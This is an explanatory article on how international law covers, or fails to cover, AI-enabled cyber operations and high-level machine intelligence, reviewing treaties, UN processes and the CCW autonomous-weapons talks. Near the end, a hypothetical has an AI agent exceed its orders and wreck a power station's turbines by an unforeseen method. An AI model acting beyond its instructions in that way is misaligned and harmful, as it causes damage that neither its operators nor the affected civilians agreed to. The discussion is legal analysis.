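# Gaps in International Law on AI-Enabled Cyber Warfare and High-Level Machine Intelligence

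## How international law can have gaps, and the two technologies in question

International law is the body of rules that govern how states treat one another. It has no parliament, and most of its rules rest on the agreement or settled practice of states, so a new technology usually arrives before any rule written for it. Two recent cases are cyber operations that AI systems carry out or direct, and high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do all or most human work at least as well as people. No treaty deals specifically with these cyber operations, and none limits the building of high-level machine intelligence. This does not necessarily leave a gap in the law, because older and more general rules may already apply.

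For years, most international lawyers who wrote about AI wrote about autonomous weapons, machines that select and strike targets without a person choosing each one. Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotization*, a survey chapter for an Oxford handbook on global security law, covered a much wider range of harm, from a discriminatory algorithmic decision that costs someone money to a nuclear war that AI sets off. Because the harms vary so much, they thought it natural that regulators mostly worked in forums devoted to a single domain, many of which coordinate with each other. In road traffic, for example, states dealt with self-driving vehicles by amending the 1968 Vienna road traffic convention, as Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) note in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, citing the chapter.

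Other subjects have no such convention to amend. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) wrote in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that numerous AI problems "currently have no clear coverage under international law", and gave two examples, AI-enabled cyber warfare and high-level machine intelligence. They made the claim in one sentence of a paper about whether one institution or several should govern AI, and did not argue for it. "No clear coverage" could mean that no rule exists, or that a rule exists but nobody agrees on what it requires. Telling these two problems apart takes some knowledge of where the rules come from.

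### How rules come to bind states

The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, lists the sources of law that its judges apply, starting with treaties. A treaty is a written agreement that, as a rule, binds only the states that consent to it, so a state that stays out of a future treaty on AI will have no obligations under it.

Customary international law is unwritten. It forms when states generally behave in a certain way and accept that the law requires them to. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, for example, but this is not customary law because none of them thinks it has a legal duty to do so. Once a custom forms, it binds even states that never signed anything, except those that persistently objected while the rule was taking shape. Custom does not form easily around secret activity. States seldom admit to their cyber operations, and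 an unacknowledged practice is poor evidence of what states think the law requires.

General principles of law, such as good faith and the duty to repair harm wrongfully caused, fill gaps left by treaties and custom. Courts seldom decide a whole case on a general principle alone. Earlier judgments and scholars' writings help to show what the law is but do not create it.

A non-binding norm is a standard that states endorse politically without accepting a legal duty. A state that breaks a legal duty owes reparation, and the injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. A state that ignores a non-binding norm risks only criticism and lost trust, unless the same conduct also breaks a binding rule. A non-binding norm can become customary law if states follow it for long enough and begin to speak of it as law. Tallberg and colleagues add that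 non-binding texts can gain considerable strength in practice.

Most international rules on AI are of this non-binding kind. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, describes the international response as "overwhelmingly non-binding". He also cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred others had joined none.

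### What silence means: the Lotus presumption

In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish collier on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey tried and convicted the French officer who had been on watch. France protested that Turkey had to point to a rule giving it jurisdiction. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that restrictions on the independence of states "cannot therefore be presumed", so France had to show that a rule forbade the trial. France did not satisfy the court that such a rule existed.

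Under what lawyers call the Lotus presumption, states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. If the presumption applies without exception, the law has no gaps, because every action is either prohibited or permitted. A government would then need no permission to build high-level machine intelligence on its own territory, and critics would have to identify a rule against it.

The presumption rests on weaker authority than its fame suggests. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case. States later rejected the result in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allows only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state to prosecute after a collision on the high seas.

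The presumption also has a logical problem, because it works only when one state's freedom is at stake. If one state's cyber operation shuts down another's hospitals, both have an independence to protect, and a rule against presuming restrictions gives no reason to prefer the intruder's. Judge Bruno Simma raised a further objection in 2010, when the International Court of Justice applied this reasoning to Kosovo's declaration of independence. He called it an "old, tired view" of the law and argued that the law can be deliberately silent about an act, or neutral towards it, without permitting it.

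Treaties on armed conflict weaken the Lotus presumption. The Martens clause, which dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899, provides that in cases treaties do not cover, people remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Lotus is probably best read as a rule about who has to prove what. It does not establish that a state may do anything that is not expressly prohibited.

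### A question the court left open

The International Court of Justice faced these problems in its 1996 Nuclear Weapons opinion. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The judges found nothing in treaty or custom that specifically authorised either. By eleven votes to three, they also found no comprehensive and universal prohibition.

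On a strict reading of Lotus, the use of nuclear weapons should then have been lawful. But the court went on to apply general rules from the UN Charter, which prohibits the use of force between states, and from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. It held that the established principles of humanitarian law cover all weapons, including future ones. The nuclear powers had not disputed that those principles limited them. The court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful.

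The judges then said they could not "conclude definitively" whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. They split seven to seven on this finding, and the president's vote again decided the outcome. Lawyers call such a result a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". Judge Rosalyn Higgins dissented, holding that a court's job is to apply existing rules to difficult facts and that this court had declined to do so.

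The court said it lacked the basis for a firm conclusion, partly because some states had defended the use of small, "clean" weapons without showing when such use would be lawful or whether it would stay limited. A court judging an AI-directed cyber operation could easily face a similar lack of facts, since the relevant records would be in classified files or on a company's servers.

Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen's dissent bears more on high-level machine intelligence. He argued that the judges of 1927 had not imagined that one state might be able to wipe out all the others, so nobody could presume a sovereign freedom to do that. Anyone who thinks advanced AI carries a comparable danger can apply the same argument. But people dispute that danger, whereas the effects of nuclear weapons were not in doubt in 1996.

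### Five kinds of gap

People use "gap" for at least five different faults, and mending one may leave the others as they were.

The simplest kind of gap is the absence of a rule. Some of these gaps are minor and come from outdated wording. Chesterman notes that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, which has to change before ships can sail without crews. For him, the serious gap is the lack of any red line against AI that people could not control or contain. Rules can also be missing because states oppose them. According to Cihon and colleagues, states with a technological lead have broadly opposed a convention on cyber warfare. Such states have little reason to accept one if they benefit from the lack of rules.

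Another kind of fault is a disputed rule. All states accept that sovereignty exists, but they disagree about whether a cyber operation can breach it without also breaking a more specific rule. An essay from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), written after a rise in malicious operations against health infrastructure during the COVID-19 pandemic, said the question had divided scholars and governments. A new treaty might settle such a dispute, but so might enough states publicly stating the same view.

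A rule can also be clear and still leave no identifiable responsible party. Opinio Juris' *International Law for a Fragile World* (2026) describes AI systems whose effects "cannot be traced back to a single, intelligible decision", because design, operation and outcome have become disconnected. How serious this problem is depends on whether one wants to hold a state or an individual responsible. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that when a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, the state is responsible for what the system does, whoever or whatever carried out the action. Finding a guilty individual is harder, because the machine cannot form criminal intent and may act so fast that no commander has any warning before the harm is done.

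Without monitoring, states cannot tell whether others are following a rule. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to review new weapons for compliance with international law, but not to publish the reviews. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, no state has publicly disclosed such a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. Some states may have reviewed these tools carefully and others not at all, but outsiders cannot know which.

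International law can lack enforcement even when the rule, the breach and the responsible state are all established. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if both have consented to its jurisdiction, and any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto action there. In 1986 the court ruled against the United States for mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting armed rebels. Later that year the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and Nicaragua had no way to make it pay reparations.

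For the first two faults, Tallberg and colleagues list three ways to develop the law: states can reinterpret an existing rule, add to it, or write a new framework. Reinterpretation takes the least effort, and most governments say they favour it for military AI. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* reports a prevailing consensus among states that the UN Charter and international humanitarian law already govern military AI. But agreement that the existing rules apply does not by itself establish how they apply, or provide inspectors or penalties.

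### AI-enabled cyber operations

A cyber operation is the use of computer networks to spy on, disrupt, alter or damage systems or data. UN documents usually call these operations "ICT activities", where ICT stands for information and communication technologies. A cyber operation is AI-enabled when an AI system carries out or directs a substantial part of the work, whether or not a person approves each step. An operation in which an AI system chooses its own next move inside a foreign network clearly qualifies, but an analyst's use of a chatbot to translate a stolen document does not.

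The hard cases lie between those. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, writes that states increasingly use AI to detect vulnerabilities, analyse large volumes of data and support their operations. How much of that use counts as "substantial" is a matter of judgement.

The term "cyber warfare" is misleading because most cyber operations take place outside any armed conflict, where international humanitarian law does not apply. Even within a conflict, "attack" has a narrow meaning. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential expert restatement of how international law applies to cyber operations, defines a cyber attack by its effects, roughly injury, death or physical damage. Copying a ministry's files would not count as an attack, even if an AI system did all the work.

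### High-level machine intelligence

The term "high-level machine intelligence" comes from surveys of AI researchers, which define it differently. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, of whom 170 replied. They defined a machine as having this level of intelligence when it can practise "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They wanted a definition based on behaviour and a new term that would not tie the survey to any camp. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom also conceded that they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people do. These can differ greatly because a few occupations employ very large numbers of people.

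*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey by Katja Grace and four colleagues, sets a much higher threshold. It says high-level machine intelligence is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Falling short on a single task is enough to miss this threshold. Cost also matters, so a machine that outperformed every surgeon at twice the cost would not yet meet the standard for surgery, but a fall in chip prices could allow it to do so without any change in its abilities.

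*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) kept that wording for some respondents and added a third definition, which describes human-level machine intelligence as machines that can together perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This definition replaces the vague terms "most" and "typical human" with more precise ones, and it drops the cost test.

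Loose wording makes survey answers noisy, but in a treaty it would also determine when duties begin. A ban that used the phrase "every task" might take effect only after machines had surpassed people at nearly everything. A ban that used "most professions" would apply sooner but lead to long disputes over how to count them. All three definitions also describe a finished system, so a state that wanted to prevent one would need a criterion it could measure during development.

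As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. These models cannot yet do the work of most human professions, let alone every task, partly because much paid work is physical. The leading developers also have stronger unreleased models.

### Why the two belong together

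Cihon and colleagues grouped AI-enabled cyber warfare and high-level machine intelligence as potentially high-risk applications that a single international body might take on, though a hostile act against a foreign network arguably has little in common with the building of a very capable machine. They also wrote that rules on computing power would affect almost every use of AI, because progress depends so heavily on it. A state that limited the hardware available for high-level machine intelligence would also limit the development of cyber tools.

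The link has since become more concrete, because the general-purpose models that developers are pushing towards human-level work also find flaws in software. Chesterman observes that there is no consensus on red lines for uncontrollable AI, but that in mid-2026 worries about cybersecurity after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, showed signs of changing the calculation.

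Ebrahim Afsah's chapter on national security in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* also considers cyberspace and a possible future superintelligence together. He finds that most of the risks can be brought under existing normative frameworks, which is nearly the opposite of what Cihon and colleagues conclude. His view is easier to believe of cyber operations, because they cross borders and harm someone, and international law has many general rules about states harming each other. But a company that trains a powerful model in its own country has not yet harmed any other state, so a rule that applies only after harm occurs would come too late to prevent the danger that worries people most.

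## What existing treaties and UN processes cover

Some of the texts governments have produced on AI and on state conduct in cyberspace have titles that suggest they cover AI-enabled cyber operations or high-level machine intelligence. The table lists eight texts that a lawyer would check. Of these, only the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act create legal duties, and both exclude military uses.

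| Instrument or forum | Subject | Legal force | Status in late 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that ratify it | Open for signature since September 2024 | Article 3: national defence, national security if a party so chooses, and most research before release |
| EU AI Act | Safety and rights rules for AI in the EU market | Binding law within the EU | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in | Article 2(3): systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
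| Global Digital Compact | Digital cooperation, including AI | Non-binding | Adopted September 2024 | No clause limits advanced AI; a separate text deals with military AI |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Yearly summary of the evidence on AI | Advisory | Set up August 2025 | Its mandate covers only non-military AI and rules out prescribing policy |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239 | Military AI | Non-binding | Adopted 24 December 2024 | The preamble excludes civilian AI |
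| General Assembly resolution 80/58 | Military AI | Non-binding | Adopted 1 December 2025; meeting held June 2026 | Arranges talks and sets no limits |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention | Undecided | Mandate runs through 2027 and 2028 | The working description requires a "weapon" that can "engage" a target |
| Global Mechanism | State conduct in cyberspace | Non-binding so far | First substantive session held July 2026 | No exclusion of AI, but no rule specific to it |

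### Rules for civilian AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is the nearest thing to a general treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The United States, Canada and Japan signed the convention alongside European states, but signing does not yet bind a state to its duties. The convention takes effect once five states ratify it, including at least three Council members.

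Article 3 provides that matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". The convention therefore does not cover an army that sends an AI system into another state's networks. The wording is looser for national security, where a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that it respects international law and its democratic institutions. If an intelligence agency ran the same operation, its government would decide whether the convention applied. Militaries and intelligence services carry out most state cyber operations, so the convention covers very few of these operations.

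The same article exempts research and development on AI systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a very capable model could rely on this exemption for most of the period that matters, though a reckless test might bring the work back under the convention.

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. It excludes AI systems that organisations market or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act still covers a general-purpose model as a commercial product if it has both civilian and military customers, but it does not cover an army's own use of the model.

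The Act comes closest of the eight to regulating powerful AI as such. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it, passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities among those risks. But the Act does not limit how capable a model may be, and it does not apply to developers outside the EU that never offer their models there.

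The UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider political declaration. In the Compact, states promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) notes that, in the Pact itself, heads of state decided only to keep assessing the risks and possible opportunities of military AI.

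*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, discusses the scientific panel under civilian AI because the General Assembly confined the panel's mandate to the non-military domain. The panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity and produce one summary report a year, which must be policy-relevant but not prescriptive. They could report that AI systems had begun to match people at most jobs, but they could not recommend a limit or make a developer hand over its data.

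### Military AI in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024. It was the Assembly's first resolution on military AI, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. States affirmed in it that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system, from design to decommissioning. They also specified that the resolution "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

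That sentence and the scientific panel's mandate divide AI into civilian and military halves, each with its own forum. The strongest models do not fit this division well, because the same general-purpose model can serve office workers and a military cyber command. Such a model probably counts as civilian while a company is training it and before any armed force has bought it. If so, diplomats who discuss military AI would take it up only after it existed.

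The resolution also asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. Those areas could include military cyber operations, which arguably fit better in this process than in any other UN process on AI. The Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarised the states' replies.

The Assembly followed with resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025. According to UNODA, it called a three-day informal exchange in Geneva, open to governments, companies and academics. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Russia, the United States, Burundi, Israel and North Korea voted against. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

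That large majority voted to hold a meeting. At the same sitting, a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including any that use AI, passed by only 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, the United Kingdom, Russia and the United States all opposed it. States were evidently more willing to discuss military AI than to accept a specific demand, even a non-binding one.

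The exchange, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, was the first UN meeting of its kind. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States stayed away. Participants heard about software that recommends courses of action to commanders and about targeting systems such as Maven, which US forces had used earlier in the year to help identify targets in Iran. Many feared that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and make unintended escalation more likely.

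The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants did not agree on any of them, and Russia's representative opposed all binding measures. Most of the discussion was about conventional operations, and some was about nuclear command. Klare does not mention cyber operations, but the account is short.

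Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the exchanges could lead to a single, more permanent forum on military AI. They do not expect this to be easy, because many separate initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make norms together. Such a forum could cover cyber operations if states wanted it to.

### The autonomous weapons talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty has 128 parties and restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. A group of governmental experts (GGE) has led the discussions since 2017. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a new protocol.

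In 2023 the parties gave the group until the end of 2026 to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised as discussions went on.

Support grew during these years for a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law and limit all others. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December 2025 draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), shows how this could work. It prohibits using systems that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other systems, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should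 restrict target types, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time and ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

Most of the prohibitions restate law that already binds states in armed conflict. The human role was harder to agree on. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control. Bruun and colleagues explain that the United States considered such control only useful guidance on how to comply.

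The group reached agreement at its last session, in early September 2026, but only after dropping some of the draft. One paragraph had said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing" or acquiring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. Many negotiators wanted it, but the chair deleted it on 3 September. According to an automatic transcript of that day's session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. The negotiators could not agree on a verb because they did not know whether they were writing law.

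The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair called the outcome monumental, and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to human control set no new legal standards and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

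At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the parties then had to decide what to do with the report. Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, 42 parties had declared themselves ready to negotiate from the rolling text, and by August 2026 the number was 66, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. During the conference the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

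Because decisions required consensus, these numbers did not settle anything. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the EU, so delegates continued informally (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, citing Politico and NPR). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

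Negotiators announced a compromise on 21 November. The experts will "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only after it is drafted whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference's Swiss president defended the compromise as a significant step forward. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate them.

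The word "elaborate" is perhaps a little stronger than the wording of the 2023 mandate, and supporters of a treaty now have an agreed text to start from. But Russia still sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and any party can still block a protocol in 2028. States that want a treaty could move to the General Assembly or negotiate outside the UN, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The main military powers would probably not join the resulting treaty.

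### Why software that breaks nothing fits poorly

Even a binding protocol would probably miss most AI-enabled cyber operations. Under the December draft, a lethal autonomous weapon system must include at least one weapon and, as a whole, be able to find, choose and "engage" a target without an operator stepping in. Software on its own qualifies only if it counts as a weapon, and the draft does not define "weapon".

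States argued at length over whether to keep the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that the United States, Russia, China and India were among those that insisted on keeping it because it appears in the group's mandate, while many others pointed out that autonomous weapons can also damage objects. The draft keeps the word but adds that a system still fits the description if it can be used merely to injure people or to "damage or destroy objects". This might cover an AI agent that wrecks a power station's turbines, provided states agreed to call the agent a weapon. It is hard to see how it would cover one that locks a hospital out of its patient records, because that could badly harm the hospital while every machine in the building still worked.

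The draft's safeguards also suit physical weapons better than cyber weapons. Under the draft, states should confine an autonomous weapon to "a defined perimeter" and use it only against military objects. A perimeter means little for code that moves between networks, and limiting attacks to military objects is difficult when armed forces send much of their traffic over the same commercial networks as everyone else. Some measures would work well for cyber weapons, such as the means of deactivation and the restriction on a system changing its own mission. But because the CCW applies only in armed conflict, even a well-adapted protocol would not cover the many cyber operations states carry out in peacetime.

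The description is provisional, so a state could propose a wider one in 2027, but the record of the talks gives little reason to expect the proposal to succeed. India, Japan and Singapore favoured narrow wording partly because they feared that broader wording might cover guided missiles. Governments with that concern are unlikely to accept a description that also covers malware.

### The Global Mechanism

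Cyber operations have their own UN forum, the Global Mechanism, which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) calls "permanent, open and inclusive". States had previously discussed the subject in a series of temporary groups, beginning in 2004. The last of these groups spent its final session, in July 2025, settling the design of the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) describes one meeting at which 22 speakers lined up to comment on a draft they had received the evening before.

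The Global Mechanism's agenda comes from those groups. States discuss threats, voluntary norms, how international law applies, measures to build confidence between governments, and help for countries with weaker defences. All UN members can take part and decisions require consensus, so any member can block a new norm or a recommendation for a treaty. The mechanism does not investigate incidents or rule on who broke a norm.

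Two thematic groups are meant to do more detailed work between the yearly plenary sessions. Australia and Egypt lead the group where AI would most naturally come up, which covers emerging threats and how new technology affects critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the other, on the basic capacities that states need to protect infrastructure and apply the agreed norms. International law has no group of its own, and in July 2026 it shared one day of the plenary with two other items.

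That first substantive plenary met in New York from 20 to 24 July under Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary of the week, reports that speakers described AI as a force multiplier. France, Japan, Brazil and others said that AI automates the search for vulnerabilities, speeds up malicious operations, enables convincing phishing on a large scale and helps actors with few resources take part. Ransomware, state proxies and commercial spyware were also among the main concerns.

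Delegations asked the mechanism not to duplicate discussions in other UN processes, including those on the impact and governance of AI. This is sensible when diplomats are short of time, but the other processes are poorly placed to address AI-enabled cyber operations. The scientific panel is not allowed to examine military AI, and the CCW talks are about weapons. The military AI exchanges could discuss cyber operations, but they have no permanent mandate. If every forum leaves these operations to the others, none will draft rules for them.

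The mechanism may also struggle to get good evidence. Some states objected to the accreditation of outside organisations, including the Royal Institute of International Affairs, a British research institute. Defenders of those states replied that the agreed procedure allows objections and helps keep the discussions from becoming politicised. Excluding outside organisations could be a serious loss for discussions of AI, because companies and independent researchers have much of the knowledge about what the models can do. The chair has since begun to assemble a pool of experts for the thematic groups, which may help.

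### What no instrument covers

Suppose an intelligence agency, in peacetime, directs an AI agent to disable a foreign hospital's patient records. Its government can invoke the national security exclusions in the Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act. A CCW protocol would not apply because there is no armed conflict, and the resolutions on military AI may not apply either if the agency is civilian. The Global Mechanism deals with such conduct, and states have long endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure. But they have not agreed there on how much of an operation an agency may leave to a machine, or what it must test beforehand. The UN Cybercrime Convention deals with offences that people commit, and Russia's proposed convention on state conduct has not been adopted.

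A company that trains a system able to do most human work would face even fewer rules. If it sells the model in the EU, it has to assess and reduce systemic risks. No instrument in the table requires a government to license the training, warn other governments about it, or stop it if the company's own safety tests go badly, and the 2026 accords are voluntary. A developer that kept such a system for its own use outside the EU could probably finish building it without coming under any of the eight instruments.

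## The view that existing law already governs AI-enabled cyber operations

Many lawyers hold that, even without a dedicated treaty, the general rules on force and armed conflict bind a state that sends an AI agent into a foreign network just as they bind one that sends a bomber. In *Artificial Intelligence, Law, and National Security*, Afsah (2022) holds that existing law already covers most security risks from AI. He also doubts that competing states would give up the advantages of AI by treaty.

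He borrows an analogy from Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war. The use of submarines in the First World War led to frantic calls for new rules, but states eventually settled for a statement that the existing rules applied to submarines. Dinstein expects that a convention on cyber warfare would be equally "anodyne".

The submarine shows that old rules can cover a new weapon, but it is poor evidence that they will be followed or enforced. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all sank merchant ships without warning. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had breached the rules on submarine warfare, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the Allies had done the same.

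### Why the tool matters so little

Antonio Coco, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes international law as "technologically neutral", meaning it applies whatever tools a state uses. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 Nuclear Weapons opinion that the UN Charter's rules cover any use of force, "regardless of the weapons employed". In 2013 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that international law, and the Charter in particular, applies in cyberspace. The General Assembly later confirmed this, as Biggio and Kastelic recount in their 2026 UNIDIR study, *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*.

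On this view, critics are wrong to look for a rule about AI agents, because most of the relevant rules concern an operation's effects on people and property. A burnt-out generator, for example, is the same loss whether a saboteur, a programmer or an AI system caused it.

Autonomy is not new in cyber operations either. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* defines it as a system's ability to pursue its goal without direct or real-time human control. People still control such a system by setting its goal and limits beforehand. The paper's main example is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that the United States and Israel reportedly built to disrupt Iran's uranium enrichment. The Iranian plant was not connected to outside networks, so the software had to find its targets and act on them without instructions.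 It damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. Lawyers who assessed Stuxnet focused on this damage, and few thought the software's autonomy made a legal difference.

Suppose, for example, that State A and State B are in a crisis but have not yet exchanged fire. State A's military orders an AI agent to shut down a gas-fired power station in State B that supplies both an army base and a city. The agent succeeds, and the shutdown damages the station's turbines.

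### Whether State A has used force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other. The main exceptions are self-defence and action that the Security Council authorises. The Charter does not define force, so lawyers compare cyber operations with non-cyber ones. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, treats a cyber operation as a use of force when its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would qualify. The International Court of Justice used that phrase in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment to distinguish armed attacks from lesser incidents.

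The United States has long reasoned in this way. A US statement reproduced in *Use of force*, a reference page from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, gives three examples of cyber force: causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area, and disabling air traffic control so that aircraft crash. In a later statement on the same page, the Defense Department's lawyers ask whether the damage would count as force if a missile or a mine had caused it. The Congressional Research Service (2024) likewise treats cyber weapons with such physical effects as force.

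A small bomb could have damaged State B's turbines in the same way, so State A has very probably used force. The agent's role does not change this. Even France's broader criteria for operations that cause no physical damage, which the CCDCOE page also lists, concern matters such as who started the operation, how deep the intrusion went and what the target was, not how much of the work a machine did.

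State B may respond with force only if it has suffered an armed attack, the gravest form of force. The threshold is uncertain, and the Tallinn Manual's experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet had crossed it. The United States does not distinguish armed attacks from other unlawful uses of force, and claims a right of self-defence against all of them. State B's legal argument would be stronger if people had died in the blackout, but it would be the same whether an AI agent or a human team had carried out the operation.

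AI makes a difference if the damage was an accident. Suppose State A wanted only a one-hour blackout, but its AI agent wrecked the turbines by a method nobody had foreseen. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can use force without intending to. Human hackers make mistakes too, but a state that lets an agent choose its own methods is likely to face this question more often.

AI also matters if State B's defences strike back automatically. The Australian Army Research Centre considers this much harder to do lawfully than a planned operation. Before using force in self-defence, State B has to establish that it has suffered an armed attack and who was behind it, and its response has to be necessary and proportionate. An automatic system would have to make all these judgements within moments. If it attributed the attack to the wrong country, State B could itself use force unlawfully.

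### Whether the power station is a lawful target

International humanitarian law applies only in an armed conflict. The damage to the turbines probably starts one between the two states, although CCDCOE's *Cyber operations as a trigger of the law of armed conflict* describes the law as unsettled for operations that merely disrupt infrastructure. Once a conflict exists, humanitarian law binds both sides equally, whichever of them broke the UN Charter.

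Schmitt, who directed work on the Tallinn Manual, explains in *"Attack" as a Term of Art in International Law* that an armed attack under the UN Charter allows a state to respond in self-defence, whereas an attack in humanitarian law is a kind of military operation to which particular restrictions apply. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines an attack in this second sense as an act of "violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence".

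Whether an operation is an attack depends on its effects, so typing a command can be an attack if someone could reasonably expect it to cause injury or damage. States disagree about whether operations that only stop a system from working are attacks, but this disagreement does not matter when turbines break. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* quotes the Czech Republic, which looks for effects comparable to those of conventional weapons, and Costa Rica, which does not require physical damage. Both would presumably call State A's operation an attack if its planners could have expected the damage.

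The principle of distinction requires states to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances. According to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, the rules on military objectives apply to cyber operations as they do to physical ones, though applying them can raise new difficulties.

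Humanitarian law classifies a power station that serves both soldiers and civilians as either a military objective or a civilian object. If the base depends on the station, the station can be a military objective even though a whole city uses it. If the base has ample generators, State A gains little from disabling the station, which probably remains a protected civilian object. The use of AI does not affect this classification.

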